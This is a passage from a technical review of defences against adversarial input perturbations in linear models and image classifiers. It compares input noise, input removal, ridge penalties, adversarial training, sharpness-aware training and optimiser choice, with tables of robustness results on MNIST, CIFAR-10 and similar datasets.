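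The paper's remedy for that case is to rescale the inputs first, so that the attacker can change all of them by the same amount. In the earlier example with m = 100, GD then learns the weight on the hard-to-corrupt input 10,000 times as fast as the other weight, and can stop before the other weight has grown. The developer must know the shape of the attack in advance to choose the scales.

### Noise in the training inputs

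Adding fresh random noise to the training inputs, while keeping the targets the same, is another way to apply a ridge penalty. Noise of variance v in every input adds ½v‖w‖² to a linear model's expected loss, so training on noisy inputs minimises the ridge objective with λ = v. In the three-frequency problem, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives the same weights, (4.95, 9.62, 0), as a ridge penalty with λ = 0.0001.

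Bishop showed in 1995 that, for nonlinear models, adding small amounts of noise to the inputs during training acts as a penalty on the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. Because this gradient measures sensitivity, penalising it in a network targets sensitivity more directly than penalising the size of the weights.

A developer who knows that the high frequency is irrelevant can also add noise to it alone. With noise of variance 1, the weight on that frequency halves every 69 steps on average, even at a step size of 0.01, and the relevant weights keep their true values. With one random draw per example, the irrelevant weight keeps fluctuating around zero until the step size becomes small.

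Random noise takes almost no compute to generate, but it is a weak substitute for worst-case changes. To do as much damage as an attack, noise has to be about √d times as long, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 55 times. If pixels range from 0 to 1, noise strong enough to match an attack of length 0.5 would hide most of the image.

### Removing inputs

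If a developer deletes an irrelevant input before it reaches the model, corrupting that input cannot affect the output. This method needs no penalty and does not bias the other weights, but the developer must keep deleting the input when the model is in use. Filtering only the training images, as Ma and colleagues did in their first frequency test, would be a poor defence because the model can keep nonzero weights on the missing frequencies.

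Averaging redundant raw inputs is better than deleting some of them. If a developer deletes one of two copies of an input, the model can no longer average them, and random noise does twice as much damage. Replacing both copies with their average removes only the irrelevant difference between them.

Treating a relevant input as irrelevant reduces accuracy. In the three-frequency problem, deleting the middle frequency raises the standard risk from zero to 0.125, half the risk of a model that always outputs zero. Variance does not measure relevance, so the common rule of keeping the directions with the most variance can discard relevant inputs. In the earlier regression with x1 = y plus noise and x2 = 0.1·y, a rule that keeps 99 per cent of the variance discards x2, the only input that determines the target exactly, and raises the standard risk from zero to 0.041.

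Here the mistake also removes a non-robust feature, so the model becomes less sensitive as well as less accurate. Filtering high frequencies out of photographs seems to have a similar effect, since it lowers accuracy on clean images by a few points. The irrelevant frequencies probably differ between datasets, so a filter that suits one may not suit another.

### Adversarial training in linear regression

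Adversarial training changes each training input in the worst way within a limit ε and then updates the model on the changed input. It therefore minimises the adversarial risk on the training set. For a linear model with an ℓ2 limit, the average loss over the training examples is

½·mean(ei²) + ε‖w‖·mean(|ei|) + ½ε²‖w‖²,

where ei is the error on example i. The last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε², and the middle term is what sets adversarial training apart from ridge. Ridge always accepts some error, because the square of a tiny error is negligible and smaller weights reduce the penalty. The middle term makes even a tiny error cost an amount proportional to its size. For small ε, shrinking the useful weights then does not pay.

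In the three-frequency problem with unlimited data, adversarial training returns exactly (5, 10, 0) for any ε up to about 0.043. With ε = 0.04 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent halves the irrelevant weight in at most 43,000 steps. This is about a sixteenth of the time ridge takes with λ = 0.0001, and it introduces no bias. However, the useful range of ε is narrow, and from about 0.1 upwards adversarial training sets every weight to zero.

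For a finite training set with more inputs than examples, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm solution up to the threshold on ε described earlier, which *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives as

1/(n·max|αi|).

Here n is the number of examples, and αi is the contribution of example i to the minimum-norm solution scaled to length 1. A single example with a large contribution therefore lowers the threshold. At the other extreme, the weights are all zero if and only if ε is at least ‖Σ yi·xi‖/Σ|yi|.

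Khoury shows that every solution to the same objective has zero weight in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, because removing such weight leaves the errors unchanged and shortens the weight vector. Khoury also proves that the solution is unique for every ε except possibly one, the reciprocal of the length of the minimum-norm solution, so any optimiser that converges reaches the same model, whether it is GD or an adaptive method.

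For example, suppose the n training inputs are perpendicular to one another and have length L, and the targets are ±1. Both thresholds and Khoury's exceptional value then equal L/√n. Below this value, the model fits every example exactly, and above it, the model always outputs zero. At L/√n, the minimum-norm solution and all its scaled-down versions have the same loss.

The minimum-norm solution is not always what a developer wants. If the targets are noisy, an exact fit cannot be optimally robust, so ε should be above the threshold. In the classification problem where adaptive methods did badly, the threshold is about 0.82 for 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. ℓ2 adversarial training never finds the ideal classifier for that problem, and neither does gradient descent started at zero, because the ideal classifier is not a weighted sum of training inputs.

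Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, also does not always have a unique solution. With two copies of one input and a target of 2·x1, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have a sum of 2, so the training favours neither, even though they differ in their sensitivity to random noise.

How much each method reduces reliance on a non-robust feature depends on how strongly the method is applied. The next table gives results for the earlier regression, which has a robust but noisy input x1, a non-robust input x2 that determines the target, and an irrelevant input x3. Adversarial risk is computed at ε = 0.1.

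| Training method | Weights on x1, x2 and x3 | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD from zero | (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0001 | (0.10, 8.9, 0) | 0.0005 | 0.42 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | (0.83, 0.83, 0) | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.02 | (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | (0.86, 0.38, 0) | 0.038 | 0.064 |

All these methods remove the weight on x3, but only the stronger versions of ridge and adversarial training move most of the weight from x2 to x1, and that shift raises the standard risk. A small penalty or a small ε is therefore enough to select the less sensitive of two equally accurate models, but reducing reliance on non-robust features makes the model less accurate on clean data. Adding noise with variance λ to the training inputs gives the same results as ridge.

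The right ε for adversarial training is hard to know in advance. Faghri and colleagues found that, in linear classification, adversarial training reached the most robust classifier only with the largest ε that any classifier could withstand. A developer who doesn't know that value has to train several models to search for it. A penalty on the weights avoids this search, because even a very small penalty leads to the most robust classifier, provided it uses the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

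They also explain why adversarial training can miss that classifier even with the right ε. It minimises an average loss, which may be lower for a model that gets one training example wrong and is very confident about the rest than for a model that gets every example right by a small margin.

### Adversarially trained networks

Khoury's uniqueness theorem does not extend to networks. Even with two linear layers, the objective is not convex, so different optimisers can stop at different solutions. Khoury trained networks on attacked images with the five optimisers compared earlier and used the same robustness score.

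| Dataset and attack | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.54 | **0.56** | 0.53 | **0.56** | 0.51 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | **0.66** | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | **0.51** | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.24 | **0.26** | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In every row, the worst optimiser with adversarial training beats the best one with ordinary training, so the training method matters much more here than the optimiser. Adversarial training reduced the differences between optimisers on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and the differences can be larger at particular attack sizes. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy was 91.5 per cent for SGD and 83.5 per cent for AdaGrad. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 45 per cent for SGD with momentum and 34 per cent for RMSProp.

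These scores again come from one final model per combination. Adversarial training took about ten times as long as ordinary training because every update requires an attack of many steps. Khoury could therefore try only some of the settings.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) compares SGD, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The first number is for clean images and the second is for images under the same kind of attack.

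| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6; 45.8 | 65.2; 39.6 | 78.0; 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0; 44.1 | 69.9; 42.5 | 83.2; 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0; 41.1 | 73.4; 42.6 | 82.1; 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7; 31.0 | 17.9; 12.1 | 60.7; 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2; 34.3 | 17.0; 12.9 | 60.4; 31.8 |

For four of the five networks, the optimisers rank in the same order on clean images as on attacked ones. Most of the gaps in robustness could therefore arise because one optimiser trained the network better overall, rather than because it found a less sensitive solution of equal accuracy. The closest match is between SGD and Muon on PreActResNet-18, where clean accuracy differs by 0.6 points and SGD is 1.9 points more robust. AdamW's results on the two transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L) are not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so training had largely failed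 there. In ImageNet training against a mix of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, SGD was best on both clean and attacked images.

To explain Muon's results, Yan and colleagues prove that Muon with weight decay λ keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix below about 1/λ, unless the norm starts higher. With their λ of 0.0005, this bound is 2,000 per layer. A network could be extremely sensitive and still satisfy the bound, so the theorem explains little about the measured robustness.

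Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with Muon against ℓ∞ attacks classified 46.7 per cent of images correctly under those attacks, but only 4.9 per cent under ℓ1 attacks of size 12. Training on both kinds raised accuracy under ℓ1 attacks to 45.7 per cent, but lowered it to 38.9 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 10 points.

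Faghri and colleagues attacked networks with changes whose strength was limited at each frequency instead of at each pixel. Against these attacks, some networks trained only to handle ordinary corruptions did about as well as adversarially trained ones. They also cite Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarial training makes networks more robust to changes at high frequencies but less robust to changes at low ones. This finding fits the regression problem, where stronger adversarial training moves weight from inputs that vary little to inputs that vary a lot.

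### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them, of length at most ρ. In linear regression, a change Δw alters the output by Δw·x, so the worst loss on an example is

½(|e| + ρ‖x‖)².

The sharpness-aware objective is the formula for adversarial training with the input and the weights exchanged. It contains no penalty on ‖w‖, so all minimisers are equally good by this measure. The slope with respect to the weight on an irrelevant input is still zero, so gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value. For regression, sharpness-aware training therefore does not reduce sensitivity to irrelevant inputs.

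In a network, sharpness-aware training may help indirectly. The effect of a first-layer weight on the output depends on how strongly its neuron influences the output through the later layers. Sharpness-aware training favours solutions in which this influence is small, which also reduces the damage from stray first-layer weights without changing the weights themselves.

Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wei and colleagues that sharpness-aware training can lead to robust models in linear classification. This does not contradict the regression result, because the proof concerns the balance between robust and non-robust features.

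Yan and colleagues combined sharpness-aware training with adversarial training. On WideResNet-34-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the combination reached 80.5 per cent accuracy on clean images and 46.1 per cent under attack, compared with 80.0 and 44.1 per cent for SGD. This is one of the few comparisons with almost equal clean accuracy. On ViT-B, the combination did worse than SGD on both measures, with 51.7 per cent on clean images and 28.1 per cent under attack.

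Sharpness-aware minimisation computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. The relative increase is smaller in adversarial training, where generating the attacks already takes most of the time. In one comparison, the sharpness-aware run took only 12 per cent longer than the run using Muon.

### Choosing among finished models

A developer can also train several models without changing the training method and keep the one that does best on corrupted test data. In linear regression, testing with random noise ranks minimisers correctly because the added error depends only on their weight norms. Testing on 1,000 noisy examples would easily distinguish the GD and signGD solutions of the three-frequency problem if both models received the same noise.

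Such a test detects sensitivity from any source, including non-robust features, but the result depends on the choice of corruption. On Caltech101, for example, whether the Adam or the RMSProp network was more robust depended on whether the inputs were corrupted by noise or by ℓ2 attacks. A developer should therefore test with several kinds of corruption and keep some back for a final check, because the chosen model's lead may be partly due to chance.

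Versions of a network saved during a single training run can also differ in robustness. Yan and colleagues saved each network at different points in training and used a small validation set to pick the version most robust to ℓ∞ attacks. For SGD on WideResNet-34-10, the chosen version classified 44.1 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 37.2 per cent for the final version. The final version was more accurate on clean images, at 82.5 per cent compared with 80.0, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have kept the more sensitive network. With sharpness-aware training, robustness did not decline in this way, and choosing an earlier version brought no benefit.

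Testing a model with random noise takes little computation, but testing it with strong attacks takes a lot. Khoury ran 100-step attacks from 10 random starting points at each of four step sizes, which required 4,000 gradient computations for each MNIST image and attack size.

Selection also cannot produce a model better than the best candidate. In the earlier example of a linear model with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, leftover starting weights would on average cause only about 8 per cent less damage in the best of 20 random seeds than in a typical run. Starting the weights at zero would remove all of this damage.
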